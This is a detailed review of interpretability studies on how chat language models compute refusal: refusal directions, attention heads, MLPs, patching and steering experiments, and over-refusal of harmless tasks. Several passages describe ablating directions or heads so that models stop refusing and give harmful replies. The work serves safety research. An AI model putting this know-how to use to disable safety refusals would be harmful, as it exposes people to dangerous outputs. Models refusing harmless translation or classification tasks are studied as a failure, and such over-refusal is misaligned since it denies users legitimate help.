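Chat models also decline requests because they lack information or an ability. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a human. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. The directions for safety categories were more similar to one another than to the rest.

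Yet all 11 directions had much the same effect on refusal rates. Adding any of them made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The directions differed in the style of reply they produced, such as citing a policy, asking for missing details or politely changing the subject. Joad and colleagues describe the directions as one shared control knob. At the strengths they report, however, both refusal rates were close to their maximum, where different directions are bound to produce similar rates.

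Removing directions had more varied effects. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests in the non-safety categories. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusals much more broadly. The direction that Arditi and colleagues found, which is closest to one of the safety directions here, therefore doesn't control all refusals equally.

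Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared safety refusals with "I don't know" refusals more closely. They used 213 sets of four prompts, with nearly the same topic and wording within each set. For example, one prompt might ask for a fictional character's phone number, which nobody can supply, and another for a private person's, which the model should not give out. The other two would ask for numbers that anyone may have, such as a public library's. They subtracted the activations on each answerable prompt from those on the matching refused prompt, then averaged the differences for each type of refusal.

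The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar, across three models and versions of them with extra refusal training. In two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, it was 0.78 and 0.72. Son and colleagues also report that each direction's projection onto the direction midway between them is 0.92 to 0.95. These projections follow from the cosine similarity, so they aren't separate evidence. The similarity is higher than most of Joad and colleagues' values, but those came from prompts on different topics and from a layer chosen for other reasons.

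The overlap between safety refusals and "I don't know" refusals is asymmetric. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals from the model's activations was right about 80% to 86% of the time on "I don't know" refusals. A classifier trained on "I don't know" refusals was right only 58% to 63% of the time on safety refusals, when guessing would give 50%. The two types differed most clearly in the last layers, where safety refusals were associated with words such as "legal" and "privacy", and "I don't know" refusals with words about what is currently available or known. Son and colleagues suggest that a model first selects refusal and then specifies the reason.

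Son and colleagues also looked for heads behind the shared direction. In each of the three models with extra refusal training, they ablated the five heads that contributed most to it. This weakened the direction more than ablating random heads did, and patching the same five heads into answerable prompts strengthened it. In these tests, they measured the strength of the direction, not whether the model refused. In the Llama and Qwen versions, the five heads sit in the last fifth of the layers, but the two types of refusal agree most between a quarter and halfway through the model, so these heads can't have produced that agreement. They write that the heads "do not by themselves establish a complete causal circuit".

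### How the direction is computed and used

A refusal direction represents the result of a computation, and projecting components' outputs onto it identifies the components that write that result. Like the list of 35 components in *Forbidden Facts*, this method can miss earlier steps. An early head that moves information about "break into" to a later position may write nothing along the refusal direction, so its measured contribution is zero even if every later contribution depends on it.

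It is just as unclear how the model uses the direction after it has been written. Later heads and MLPs have to read it and raise the scores of words like "Sorry" and "cannot". Removing the direction from the residual stream or adding it affects all of these components at once, so neither intervention shows how many there are.

The sublayers that Siu and colleagues selected are not a circuit in the sense used for the name task, either. The team changed what those sublayers wrote while the rest of the model ran normally, which is the reverse of a faithfulness test.

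## Searches that found no small refusal circuit

The most detailed search for a refusal circuit in the stricter sense is Tan's *Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT*, an informal, unreviewed report on one small chat model. Tan looked for both the components that compute the refusal direction and those that turn it into a refusal. He wrote the report to apply to MATS, a research programme, hoping to work with the interpretability researchers Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy. It probably dates from the summer of 2024, because Nanda's own deadline had already passed when MATS (2024) invited applications for that round. For a later round, Nanda, in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, told applicants to spend about 12 hours on a research problem, and 20 at most. If the earlier task was similar, the report represents a few days of work.

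Tan calls his work "a largely negative result" and doubts that a clear-cut refusal circuit exists. Gemma 2B IT is from the first generation of Google's Gemma models and is a different model from Gemma 2 2B. It has 18 layers of 8 attention heads, 144 in total, the same number as GPT-2 small.

### Pairs that differ in one word

Tan wrote three pairs of requests. One pair asks for a manual on how to assemble a bomb or a table, another for a plan to start a gang or a business, and the third for a website that sells drugs or clothes. Only the last word changes within each pair. The unmodified model refused all three harmful requests and answered all three harmless ones.

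Gemma's refusals often begin with "I cannot" or "I'm not", so he scored the first token of the reply like this:

refusal metric = logit("I") − average of all other logits

The metric was about 25 on the harmful requests and about 18 on the harmless ones.

He first patched the residual stream from harmful requests into harmless ones. Up to about layer 6, patching had an effect only at the word that differs between the two requests, where it restored the full metric. After layer 12, only the last token position mattered. In between, the effect gradually moved from one position to the other, so the middle third of the model must carry the information to the end of the prompt. The refusal direction developed over roughly the same layers. Its strength was identical on harmful and harmless requests up to layer 3. The gap then widened until layer 12 and stayed about the same after that.

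### Single blocks and groups of layers

Tan next patched one block at a time, either one MLP or all the attention heads in one layer. He replaced the block's values on harmful requests with its values on harmless ones to test whether the block was necessary for refusal. Most patches barely changed the metric, and the attention blocks had the least effect.

He considered three explanations. Many blocks might each contribute a little, the metric might respond only when the refusal direction crosses a threshold, or later components might compensate through self-repair. To test the threshold idea, he held the direction at various strengths and found that the metric rose smoothly, roughly in a straight line. The replies, however, did have a threshold, with the model refusing clearly from a strength of about 6. The normal strength is about 4 on harmless requests and 11 on harmful ones. By these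 figures, a harmful request could lose five of the seven points that separate it from a harmless one and still be refused.

The metric also differed between harmful and harmless requests when the refusal direction was equally strong, so something else must affect it. Tan's best guess was self-repair. Another possibility is that the model has additional refusal directions, like those Wollschläger and colleagues later found in other models.

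To test for self-repair, Tan set the refusal direction to zero at one layer and measured its strength in later layers. The earlier he removed the direction, the more of it returned. After removal at layer 5, it recovered to nearly its original strength.

Recovery after removal at layer 5 is weaker evidence of self-repair than it seems. The gap between harmful and harmless requests grows mainly between layers 3 and 12, so removal at layer 5 erases only what the first few layers have added. The later layers would still add their usual share even if they didn't compensate for the removal. To demonstrate self-repair, a researcher would have to show that they add more than usual. Recovery after removal at layer 12 would be more convincing, because the layers after that normally add little to the gap.

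Patching larger groups had much stronger effects. Tan divided the model into its first, middle and last six layers, separated attention from MLPs, and patched either the word that differs or the last position. This gave twelve groups. He counted a group as necessary if patching it moved the metric at least halfway from 25 to 18, and four groups passed:

- the early MLPs, at the word that differs
- the middle attention heads, at the last position
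- the middle MLPs, at the last position
- the late MLPs, at the last position

This fits a sequence in which early MLPs process the word's meaning, middle layers move that information and write the refusal direction, and late MLPs determine the first words of the reply. But the first step isn't specific to refusal. Replacing the early MLP outputs at the only word that differs is close to replacing the word itself, so any behaviour that depends on the word would probably give the same result. Tan also thinks the groups are too coarse to be parts of a circuit, since six MLPs do much more than compute refusal. Still, three of the four necessary groups consist of MLPs, so a list of heads alone would be incomplete.

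Tan made less progress with the late layers. The refusal direction hardly overlaps with the directions that raise individual tokens' logits (cosine similarity of at most about 0.06). It also has no unusual overlap with the part of the residual stream that affects the logits only through rescaling. Other components must therefore convert the direction into a higher logit for "I", and many seem to take part. The late attention heads contribute a lot to that logit, but patching all of them together did not stop the refusal. Tan could not explain this and took the investigation no further.

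### Eight heads that attend to the harmful word

Tan sorted the 48 heads in the middle six layers by where they attend. At the last position, eight "direct" heads gave at least 20% of their attention to the word that differs. Five "diagonal" heads attended mainly to the previous token at each position. Many of the others attended mostly to the start-of-text marker, which he took to mean they were inactive.

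He then patched the eight direct heads together, first on the three pairs and later on a large set of varied requests.

| Requests | Values patched in | Effect on the metric | Effect on the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three harmful | From harmless requests | Moved 90% of the way | No refusals |
| Three harmless | From harmful requests | Moved 70% of the way | One refusal |
| Varied harmful | From harmless requests | Still moved | Refusal rate did not fall |

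On the three harmful requests, this result is stronger than the Llama 2 result in *Refusal mechanisms*, where the model still refused after the researchers removed the six heads. The eight heads are less than 6% of the model's total. Tan also found that they wrote more of the refusal direction than the other heads did, but not more of a random direction.

The result in the opposite direction is much weaker. Moving the metric 70% of the way from 18 to 25 brings it to about 23, closer to the usual value for a harmful request than for a harmless one, but the model answered two of the three requests. When Tan patched the diagonal heads as well, most of the effect on the metric disappeared. He suggests that the two kinds of head have opposing effects, which makes it harder to treat the eight heads as a unit.

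The heads may have mattered so much because he selected them for carrying information from the harmful word to the last position, and that word is the only difference between the two requests. Patching them therefore changes the information about the word that reaches the end of the prompt, including its topic as well as its harmfulness. A high score shows that the heads carry information the decision depends on, but they may carry the same information for many other tasks.

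In the varied requests, the harmful content did not always come at the end. Tan suspects that his eight heads matter only when the last word of the request is the harmful one, and that the model uses other heads or mechanisms for other requests. The varied set also lacked pairs of requests that differ in only one word, so a patch could change much more than a request's harmfulness.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using narrow sets of prompts to find candidate components and broad sets to confirm them. A broad set should vary everything the proposed circuit is supposed to handle. They also expect different scores to agree if a circuit is correct. The eight heads are reasonable candidates from a narrow search, but they failed the broader test, where the metric and the replies led to different conclusions.

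### Refusal metrics and generated refusals

A metric can move without changing the reply because the model's first token depends on how "I" compares with the strongest alternatives. Tan's metric instead compares "I" with the average of more than 200,000 tokens, most of which could never begin a sensible reply. For example, a patch might lower "I" from 25 to 19 points above this average and lower each of the strongest alternatives even further. The metric then falls by six points, but the reply still begins with "I". The metric can also be close to its usual value for refusals when the model is more likely to begin with "Here", as when "I" is 23 points above the average and "Here" is 24 points above it.

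As in the Llama 2 experiments, "I" can begin a helpful reply as well as a refusal. When Tan measured each layer's contribution to the metric, most of it seemed to come from the early layers. He thinks this is an illusion that arises because "I" is a grammatical way to start any reply. When he subtracted the values for harmless requests from those for harmful requests, the difference came mainly from layers after 12.

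Arditi and colleagues used a metric with a clearer zero point. For each model, they chose a few tokens that typically begin its refusals and added up their probabilities to get P:

refusal metric = log(P / (1 − P))

A value of 0 means the model is as likely to begin its reply with one of these tokens as not. For Gemma, the only token on the list was "I". The researchers describe the metric as a substitute that takes less compute than generating whole replies, which they consider the most accurate test. They also used it to filter their prompts, dropping harmful ones that scored below 0 and harmless ones that scored above 0. The metric therefore agrees with the type of request partly because of how they selected the prompts.

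*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) shows how imperfectly the probability of an opening phrase can predict whether the full reply is a refusal. The team generated complete replies to 11,000 prompts with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and an AI model and human reviewers labelled them as refusals or not. The team also recorded the log-probability that each reply would begin with "I can't". About 88% of the refusals began this way, but the log-probability separated refusals from answers with an AUROC of 0.764. This means that a randomly chosen refused prompt has a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

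That test used an unmodified model. Patching can weaken the relationship further, since it can change the first token without changing the rest of the decision. This may be why the heads selected by logits in *a replication of the initial experiments on the 'Refusal Mechanism'* failed to induce refusal in Gemma 2 2B, although the difference between average activations did.

### Mistaken refusals in Llama 3.1

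In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless task, such as translating a sentence or classifying its sentiment, because the sentence mentions something disturbing. They judged patches by the model's replies, which an AI judge classified as direct answers, direct refusals or indirect refusals. A second judge from another company agreed with the first in about 95% of the cases compared.

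In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the team patched one head at a time at the last token position, replacing its output on a refused prompt with its output on an answered one, and checked whether the model changed its decision. Each of the three best heads reversed 3 of 49 mistaken refusals, or about 6%. The next two reversed 2 each. None of the 15 heads tested reversed any of the 10 refusals of harmful requests.

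The five strongest heads were all in layers 25 to 30 of the model's 32. By contrast, steering the whole residual stream at one late layer reduced over-refusal from 55% to about 18%. Maskey and colleagues conclude that many heads across several layers produce the decision, and that different tasks use different heads. They add that their experiments "do not identify the responsible circuits".

The few reversals don't necessarily point to important heads. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a yes-or-no score can make one contributor among many look decisive when that contributor happens to push the result over a threshold. Three prompts that the model barely refused would be enough to produce the best result here, and picking the best heads from a larger set makes a lucky result more likely.

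Pooling the tasks could also hide a real effect. In Llama, a single direction captured about 80% of the refusal directions that the team computed for harmful requests in different tasks, but only 47% of those for over-refusals. If the model handles over-refusals differently in translation and in sentiment analysis, a head could matter a lot for one task and still reverse few of the 49 refusals. The difference between the two kinds of refusal was only 4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B and 6 in Gemma-3-4B, so this explanation may apply mainly to Llama.

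Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, also found that ablating any single attention head in Qwen2.5-1.5B changed no refusals.

### Larger and redundant circuits

These experiments largely tested heads one at a time or on too few prompts, so a refusal circuit could still exist. Removing single heads would miss redundant pathways like the ones that may exist in Llama 2.

A search that removes one head at a time and checks only the replies would also miss heads whose contributions add up. If ten heads contributed equally to the difference Tan measured between harmful and harmless requests, eight would have to be removed before the refusal direction fell below the strength at which the model clearly refuses. The search would therefore find no effect whether ten heads contributed or a hundred.

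The samples are also too small to rule out moderate effects. If patching a head reversed 6% of harmful-request refusals, the same rate as for the best heads on over-refusals, a test on ten prompts would still find no reversals about 53% of the time. If it reversed one in five, the test would find none about 11% of the time. So 0 out of 10 doesn't show that harmful-request refusals are harder to reverse than mistaken ones. One refusal in three is also too little data to usefully estimate how often Tan's eight heads would cause refusal on other harmless requests.

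But the same reply offers little support for a *small* circuit of heads. Tan did patch heads together, and his best group stopped working on varied requests. He also found that three groups of MLPs were necessary even for the simple pairs. A circuit that includes those MLPs and different heads for different kinds of request could still exist, but it would be much larger than his eight heads. His MLP groups are too coarse to show how much larger, because a few MLPs in each group might account for most of its effect.

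Testing every combination of heads isn't practical. The 48 middle heads in Gemma 2B IT form about 377 million sets of eight, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has more than half a million pairs of heads. Researchers therefore need a way to choose promising groups before testing them, as Siu and colleagues did with whole sublayers.

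## Groups of heads and MLPs reported as refusal circuits

Several teams have chosen heads and neurons by what they attend to or what they write, then tested them as a group. Earlier, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reported that some individual attention heads matter a great deal for safety. Tests of single heads in other models have often found little effect, so the newer studies mostly look at groups. Their results are the best evidence so far that identifiable components produce refusal, but the studies disagree about which ones.

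### Heads that detect harm and heads that write refusal

*From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) describes a three-part refusal circuit in six chat models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Detection heads attend to the harmful word in a request. Safety neurons, single units inside the MLPs, then strengthen the signal, and refusal heads write along a refusal direction while the model replies.

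To find the detection heads, the team used 51 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a request to explain how to make a "bomb" or a "model". They measured how much attention the last token of the prompt gives to that word and averaged the difference over all pairs:

detection score = attention to the harmful word − attention to the harmless word in its place

To find the other two groups, refusal heads and safety neurons, they took the average residual stream while the model writes a refusal and subtracted the average while it writes a helpful reply. The heads and neurons in these groups are the ones that write most strongly along this difference during refusals. The main experiments used the top 3% of heads for each type of head, about 31 of the 1,024 in Llama 2 7B, and the top 1% of neurons, which is several thousand.

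This refusal direction is computed from the text of the replies, whereas Arditi and colleagues computed theirs before the reply begins. This direction therefore also includes any other difference between refusals and instructions, such as how often they use "I". A head that writes along this direction in every reply, whether or not the request is harmful, could also rank as a refusal head.

The most informative experiment swapped the detection heads' outputs between the two prompts of a pair. The table shows how far this moved the refusal heads' contribution to the refusal direction. A value of 0% means no change, and 100% means the contribution reached its value on the other prompt.

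| Model | Harmless values into harmful prompts | Harmful values into harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco 7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |

In every model except Llama 3, the swap had a sizeable effect in both directions. This is good evidence that the refusal heads depend on the detection heads, because the team changed nothing else. The experiment goes further than the earlier refusal experiments in Llama 2 and Gemma, which found influential heads but didn't trace a link from one group to another.

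But when the detection heads were given values from harmless prompts, the refusal heads in these five models still kept about 65% to 80% of the extra amount they write on harmful prompts. Other components must therefore also carry information about harm to them. If the effects of those components and the detection heads simply added together, both columns would show the same percentages. The higher figures in the second column suggest that the two sources overlap, with either able to supply much of the signal on its own. They could also mean that the refusal heads respond less and less to additional evidence of harm. Chu and colleagues suspect that the pathway in Llama 3 is more diffuse or partly bypasses the detection heads. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts was also much smaller in that model to begin with.

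The swap experiment measured the refusal heads' outputs but did not test whether the model refused. This matters because Tan chose his eight heads in Gemma 2B IT in much the same way, and patching them on varied requests changed his metric without reducing refusals.

Chu and colleagues checked how their heads responded to varied prompts in three of the models. The detection heads wrote roughly three to four times as much along the refusal direction on harmful requests as on harmless requests designed to look harmful. They wrote even less on difficult mathematics problems, so they don't just respond to anything hard or unusual.

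The evidence for refusal heads is weaker in Llama 2. Their average contribution was 0.235 on harmful requests, 0.145 on harmless requests that look harmful and 0.148 on ordinary harmless ones. Yet in a separate test, Llama 2 refused 69% of a sample of harmless requests that look harmful. If the refusal heads produced those mistaken refusals, their contribution should be higher on such requests than on ordinary harmless ones. Other components may produce the refusals, or the contribution at the last prompt token may be a poor measure of what these heads do once the reply has begun.

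The team did study complete replies when they amplified the components. Amplification raised the average share of safe replies to adversarial prompts from about 43% to roughly 70%. But five of the six models also refused more harmless requests, with Mistral's refusal rate rising from 32% to 48%. Amplifying the heads further often lowered the share of safe replies, in some models almost to zero, probably because it damaged the model. In one such setting, Qwen3's accuracy on a knowledge test fell from 73% to 43%.

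Removing the components lowered the share of safe replies to adversarial prompts in all six models. That test had no random control, and it doesn't show whether the models need the components to refuse ordinary harmful requests. Chu and colleagues also didn't run the circuit with everything else ablated, so the circuit has no faithfulness score to compare with those of the name or truth-value circuits.

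### How post-training changes the circuit

The components behind refusal may depend on how a model learned to refuse. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, started from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and trained each one in three ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate example replies.
- Reasoning-augmented SFT, where the examples also explain why a request is safe or harmful.
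- ORPO, where the model learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply.

They then narrowed down the components in three steps, using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and the logit difference between a refusal token and a compliance token:

1. Patch the residual stream from harmless prompts into harmful ones, one layer at a time, and keep the five layers with the largest effect.
2. Use attribution patching to pick the five most promising heads in those layers.
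3. Patch these heads and the five layers' MLPs one at a time to measure their real effects.

An effect of 1 means the patch makes the model behave as it does on the harmless prompt, so the component supports refusal. A negative effect means the component works against refusal. The table shows the component with the largest effect in each model. The number in brackets is the average rank correlation when the team repeated the ranking on resampled prompts. A correlation of 1 means the order never changed.

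| Model | SFT | Reasoning-augmented SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Head 25, layer 30 (0.75) | MLP, layer 31 (0.81) | MLP, layer 29 (0.63) |
| Gemma-2-9B | MLP, layer 40 (0.45) | MLP, layer 39 (0.93) | MLP, layer 38 (0.39) |
| Qwen3-8B | MLP, layer 32 (0.79) | MLP, layer 31 (0.90) | MLP, layer 32 (0.87) |

Eight of the nine are MLPs. The exception, head 25 in Llama, has an effect of −0.33, so it reduces refusal. Its effect shrinks to −0.20 and −0.15 with the other two training methods. The layer-31 MLP that ranks first after reasoning-augmented training has an effect of +0.90, so patching this single MLP removes most of the preference for the refusal token.

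In Qwen, MLPs have larger effects than heads under every training method the team used. After ORPO, for example, the strongest MLP has an effect of +0.48 and the strongest head +0.19. After reasoning-augmented training, the strongest MLP in both Qwen and Gemma works against refusal, with effects of −0.36 and −0.44 respectively.

In Gemma, after SFT and ORPO, all the tested components have similar effects, between +0.24 and +0.47. Nguyen and colleagues call this encoding redundant, but with redundancy, each component would normally show little effect. Ten components with effects of at least 0.24 have a total effect of at least 2.4. If the effects were additive, the total would be 1, unless other components had opposing effects. This looks more like an AND arrangement. Noise may also contribute. When the team ran the same ORPO version of Gemma twice, 18 of the 256 harmless prompts were refused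 in one run and answered in the other.

The search also favours late layers, because patching the residual stream there has a large effect wherever in the network the decision to refuse occurs. A head that carries "bomb" to the end of the prompt in layer 12 would never become a candidate. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately left out early layers because they think these mostly hold concepts of harm learned before refusal training. Their results therefore show that MLPs dominate the last step, which determines how the reply begins, but don't contradict a pathway that starts with detection heads.

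Training clearly changes the ranking, and the refusal directions changed with it. In all three models, the directions after SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction after reasoning-augmented training. It is less clear that the training method caused every difference. ORPO needs pairs of replies, so the team used a different set of 11,179 prompts for it, compared with 20,000 for SFT. After reasoning-augmented training, Gemma and Qwen also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the team had to remove this text to compare the answers.

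### Editing only part of the MLPs

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, also link refusal to MLPs. They looked for a circuit only among the MLPs' output channels, the individual numbers that each MLP adds to the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 126,976 of these channels in the layers they considered, and they kept the top 20%. The result can show which MLP outputs matter most, but not whether MLPs matter more than heads.

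To score the channels, they ran the model twice on the same harmful request, once followed by the opening of a refusal and once by the opening of a helpful reply. They then used attribution patching with integrated gradients to estimate how much each channel contributes to the difference in the next token's probabilities. Because the request is the same in both runs, components that detect harm in it are unlikely to score highly. The method is better suited to finding channels that help the model continue a refusal it has already started.

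This may explain why the chosen channels are concentrated in layers 1 to 6 and the last layer, and few are in the middle layers, where Tan found the refusal direction developing in Gemma 2B IT. Early layers process the words of the opening, and the last layer helps choose the next word.

Kasliwal and colleagues repeated the search for five categories: crime, hate, health, legal advice and sexual content. Any two of the resulting sets shared 54% to 61% of their combined channels, compared with about 11% for two random sets of the same size. They conclude that the categories largely share one circuit. However, they used the same collection of reply openings for all five categories, so some of the overlap probably comes from the openings.

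They then changed only the weights behind the chosen channels to make the model refuse more often in one category. As a control, they repeated the edit with the same number of lowest-scoring channels. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each version refused.

| Category | Llama 3.1 8B, unedited | Top channels | Lowest channels | Gemma 3 4B, unedited | Top channels | Lowest channels |
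|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 42.2 | 83.6 | 65.0 | 34.8 | 90.8 | 79.8 |
| Hate | 61.8 | 83.6 | 74.6 | 64.6 | 91.0 | 87.0 |
| Health | 12.2 | 51.4 | 19.0 | 4.6 | 52.2 | 62.6 |
| Legal | 4.4 | 42.6 | 18.8 | 1.0 | 36.8 | 27.2 |
| Sexual | 8.4 | 63.8 | 46.2 | 8.0 | 74.2 | 70.6 |

In Llama, the top channels did better than the lowest in every category, by about 20 percentage points on average. In Gemma, the average advantage was only about 4 points. The lowest channels produced more refusals on health requests, but they made the model refuse 26% of harmless requests, compared with 10% for the top channels. Training can install refusal in channels that the search ranked as least relevant, so a successful edit doesn't show that the model originally computed refusal there.

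Restricting the edit to the top channels sometimes made it more selective. For crime in Llama, editing the output weights of all the MLPs made the model refuse 86% of harmful requests but also 15.4% of harmless ones. Editing only the top channels reduced these rates to 84% and 2.6%. For sexual content, both edits made the model refuse about 64% of harmful requests, but the restricted edit caused more refusals of harmless ones.

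### Heads that lower refusal in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (2025), Yin, Leong and colleagues trained a simple classifier to estimate from the residual stream whether a model will refuse, then applied it to every token of the reasoning. In models that often comply with harmful requests, the estimated probability of refusal rose during the reasoning and levelled off, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning. Models with better safety records showed little or no drop.

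These final tokens are nearly the same in every reply, so any difference between harmful and harmless requests must come from earlier text, which only attention heads can retrieve. Yin and colleagues therefore passed each head's output at this position through the classifier separately. Most heads had little effect, but a few in the deeper layers pushed strongly against refusal. The researchers call these refusal suppression heads.

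Ablating the top 3% of these heads reduced the rate of harmful replies to below 10%. Before ablation, two of the models gave harmful replies to about 31% and 32% of direct harmful requests. This is stronger evidence than the classifier scores because it measures the replies themselves. But a lower rate of harmful replies doesn't always mean more refusals, since incoherent text is harmless too. The team avoided larger ablations when generating replies because these could make the text incoherent. In the main experiments, the team also didn't compare these heads with random ones or report how often the ablated models refused harmless requests.

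The finding still affects what a refusal circuit should include. Like the negative name movers in GPT-2, these heads work against the behaviour, so a search for components that produce refusal would miss them, and the resulting circuit couldn't explain why the model complies. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they hardly studied MLPs, so the drop may have causes besides these heads.

### An audit of attribution scores

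All of these studies rank components by some score. To test whether such scores pick neurons that matter, researchers in 2026 set the weights of selected neurons to zero and observed what changed. In five language models, attribution scores were much better than scores based on the size of activations or weights at finding neurons the model can do without.

The researchers then adapted the test to refusal by comparing harmful and harmless requests. Intervening on the neurons that attribution selected made models refuse requests involving hate and crime, while they still answered most harmless requests and wrote fluently. Random neurons from the same layers did not produce this effect. This control is stricter than the one in *From Detection to Refusal*, which drew random components from any layer, because it rules out the possibility that any neurons in those layers would have the same effect.

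However, different attribution methods selected largely different neurons, and each selection could produce refusal. Chen, Yang and colleagues similarly found that a working circuit in GPT-2 small was only one of several.

The audit also found that some of the scores with the most stable rankings were among the worst at finding neurons that matter. This weakens a common argument for refusal circuits, which is that the search gives stable results. Chu and colleagues, for example, repeated their search on random samples of 80% of their prompt pairs. The lists of refusal heads overlapped by 79% to 97%, and the lists of safety neurons by 72% to 91%. They take this as a sign that the circuit reflects intrinsic mechanisms of the model. But any two such samples share most of their pairs, and a method can be wrong in the same way every time. High overlap therefore doesn't show that the method found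 the right components, and neither do the rank correlations for Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

### Why the studies name different components

The four studies differ in what they compared and which components they allowed into the search.

| Study | Candidates | What the researchers compared | Score | Main components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | All heads and MLP neurons | Prompts that differ in one word, and the replies to them | Attention to that word, or output along the refusal direction | Early and middle detection heads, later refusal heads, neurons |
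| Nguyen and colleagues | Five MLPs and five heads | Harmful and harmless prompts | Logit difference | Mostly late MLPs |
| Kasliwal and colleagues | MLP output channels | Openings of a refusal and of a helpful reply | Change in next-token probabilities | MLPs in the first few layers and the last |
| Yin and colleagues | Attention heads | Outputs of single heads at the end of the reasoning | Classifier for refusal | Deep heads that lower refusal |

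Suppose a request mentions a bomb, and a head in layer 10 copies that information to the end of the prompt. The detection score would identify this head. The search in five late layers and the search among MLP outputs would both exclude it. The classifier would give it a low score unless its output pointed along the classifier's direction. All four results could be correct for the same model.

The kind of ablation also affects which components look important. Swapping an MLP's output between a harmful and a harmless prompt changes little of the constant push towards refusal that Siu and colleagues measured, while setting the output to zero removes all of it. This may partly explain why zeroing the safety neurons had a larger effect on the refusal heads than zeroing the detection heads did.

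Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences between models. The researchers used the same method on six models, and the link from detection heads to refusal heads was much weaker in Llama 3 than in the other five. Even models with the same name may differ. Two of these studies used Llama 3.1 8B, but Kasliwal and colleagues used Meta's chat version, while Nguyen and colleagues trained the base model themselves. Nguyen and colleagues found that the model's leading components changed with the training method.

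## How an added refusal vector spreads through a model

Cheng and colleagues added a refusal vector to the residual stream of three chat models and traced the connections that carry its effect to the output. The resulting circuits cover whole responses instead of a single token, and the team reported faithfulness scores for them.

The models were instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. The main vector was a difference of averages, like that of Arditi and colleagues. The models refused 97% to 100% of harmless prompts when the vector was added at every token position. A judge model classed 80% to 85% of the replies to harmful prompts as unsafe when the vector was subtracted, compared with at most 4% without the subtraction.

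### From one token to a whole response

Circuit searches usually compare two prompts. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the common methods require each prompt to be paired with a minimally changed version that has the same number of tokens. Such pairs are hard to find for refusal. Cheng and colleagues avoid the problem by running the same text with and without the vector. The two runs are identical up to the layer where the vector is added, so every later difference comes from the vector.

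The search then goes through a response token by token. Suppose the steered model answers a question about cooking with "I cannot provide recipes".

1. Both runs get the prompt. The steered run favours "I" as the next token and the unsteered run favours "Here". The score is logit("I") − logit("Here"), and attribution patching with integrated gradients estimates how much each connection contributes to it.
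2. Both runs get the prompt plus "I", even though the unsteered run would have chosen another word. The steered run now favours "cannot" and the unsteered run "can", which gives a new pair of tokens and a new score.
3. After "I cannot", both runs favour "provide". The score would subtract a logit from itself, so the search skips this position.
4. At the end, the researchers average each connection's estimates over all the remaining positions and all the responses.

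This removes the need for a fixed pair such as "Sorry" and "Sure", which worked badly in the Llama 2 experiments. *Query Circuits* (2025) still listed single-token outputs as a limitation of all existing circuit searches.

In Gemma, the most likely token differed between the two runs at 40,473 of 153,896 positions (about 26%). The vector may also shift the probabilities at the other positions without changing the most likely token. The team therefore repeated the search with a score that compares the full probability distributions and can use every position. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from the first search.

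The averaging is harder to judge because refusals are short and answers are long. In the Llama data, refusals supply only 1,643 of the 15,994 positions the paper lists. If every position counts equally, a connection that matters only for the opening "I cannot" gets a low average. Separate searches on refusals and answers also produced mostly faithful circuits, so the imbalance probably doesn't explain the main result. But averaging doesn't show which connections start a refusal and which keep it going. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different prompt templates activate distinct circuits, and different stages of a long response might too.

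### Circuits with thousands of connections

To test each circuit, the team let the vector's effect pass through the circuit's connections and set all other connections to their unsteered values. A faithfulness score of 0 matches the unsteered model, and 1 matches the fully steered one. The table shows the circuits that reached 0.85. The last column multiplies each circuit's size by the share of its connections that, according to the paper, lead directly to the output.

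| Model | Connections after the vector enters | Connections in the circuit | Share | Direct connections to the output in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10.2% | About 92 of 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 10.8% | About 324 of 401 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8.2% | About 499 of 529 |

The connections outside the circuit scored near 0 on their own. In Gemma and Llama, random circuits with twice as many connections scored below 0.10. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the circuits for steering refusal are "highly localized".

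The circuits leave out most of the connections but few of the components. Each head or MLP has one direct connection to the output, and so does the vector. Gemma has 99 heads and MLPs after the vector enters, so at least 91 of them must be in the circuit. The share is also above 90% in Qwen and is about 80% in Llama. By comparison, the GPT-2 name circuit uses 26 of 144 heads.

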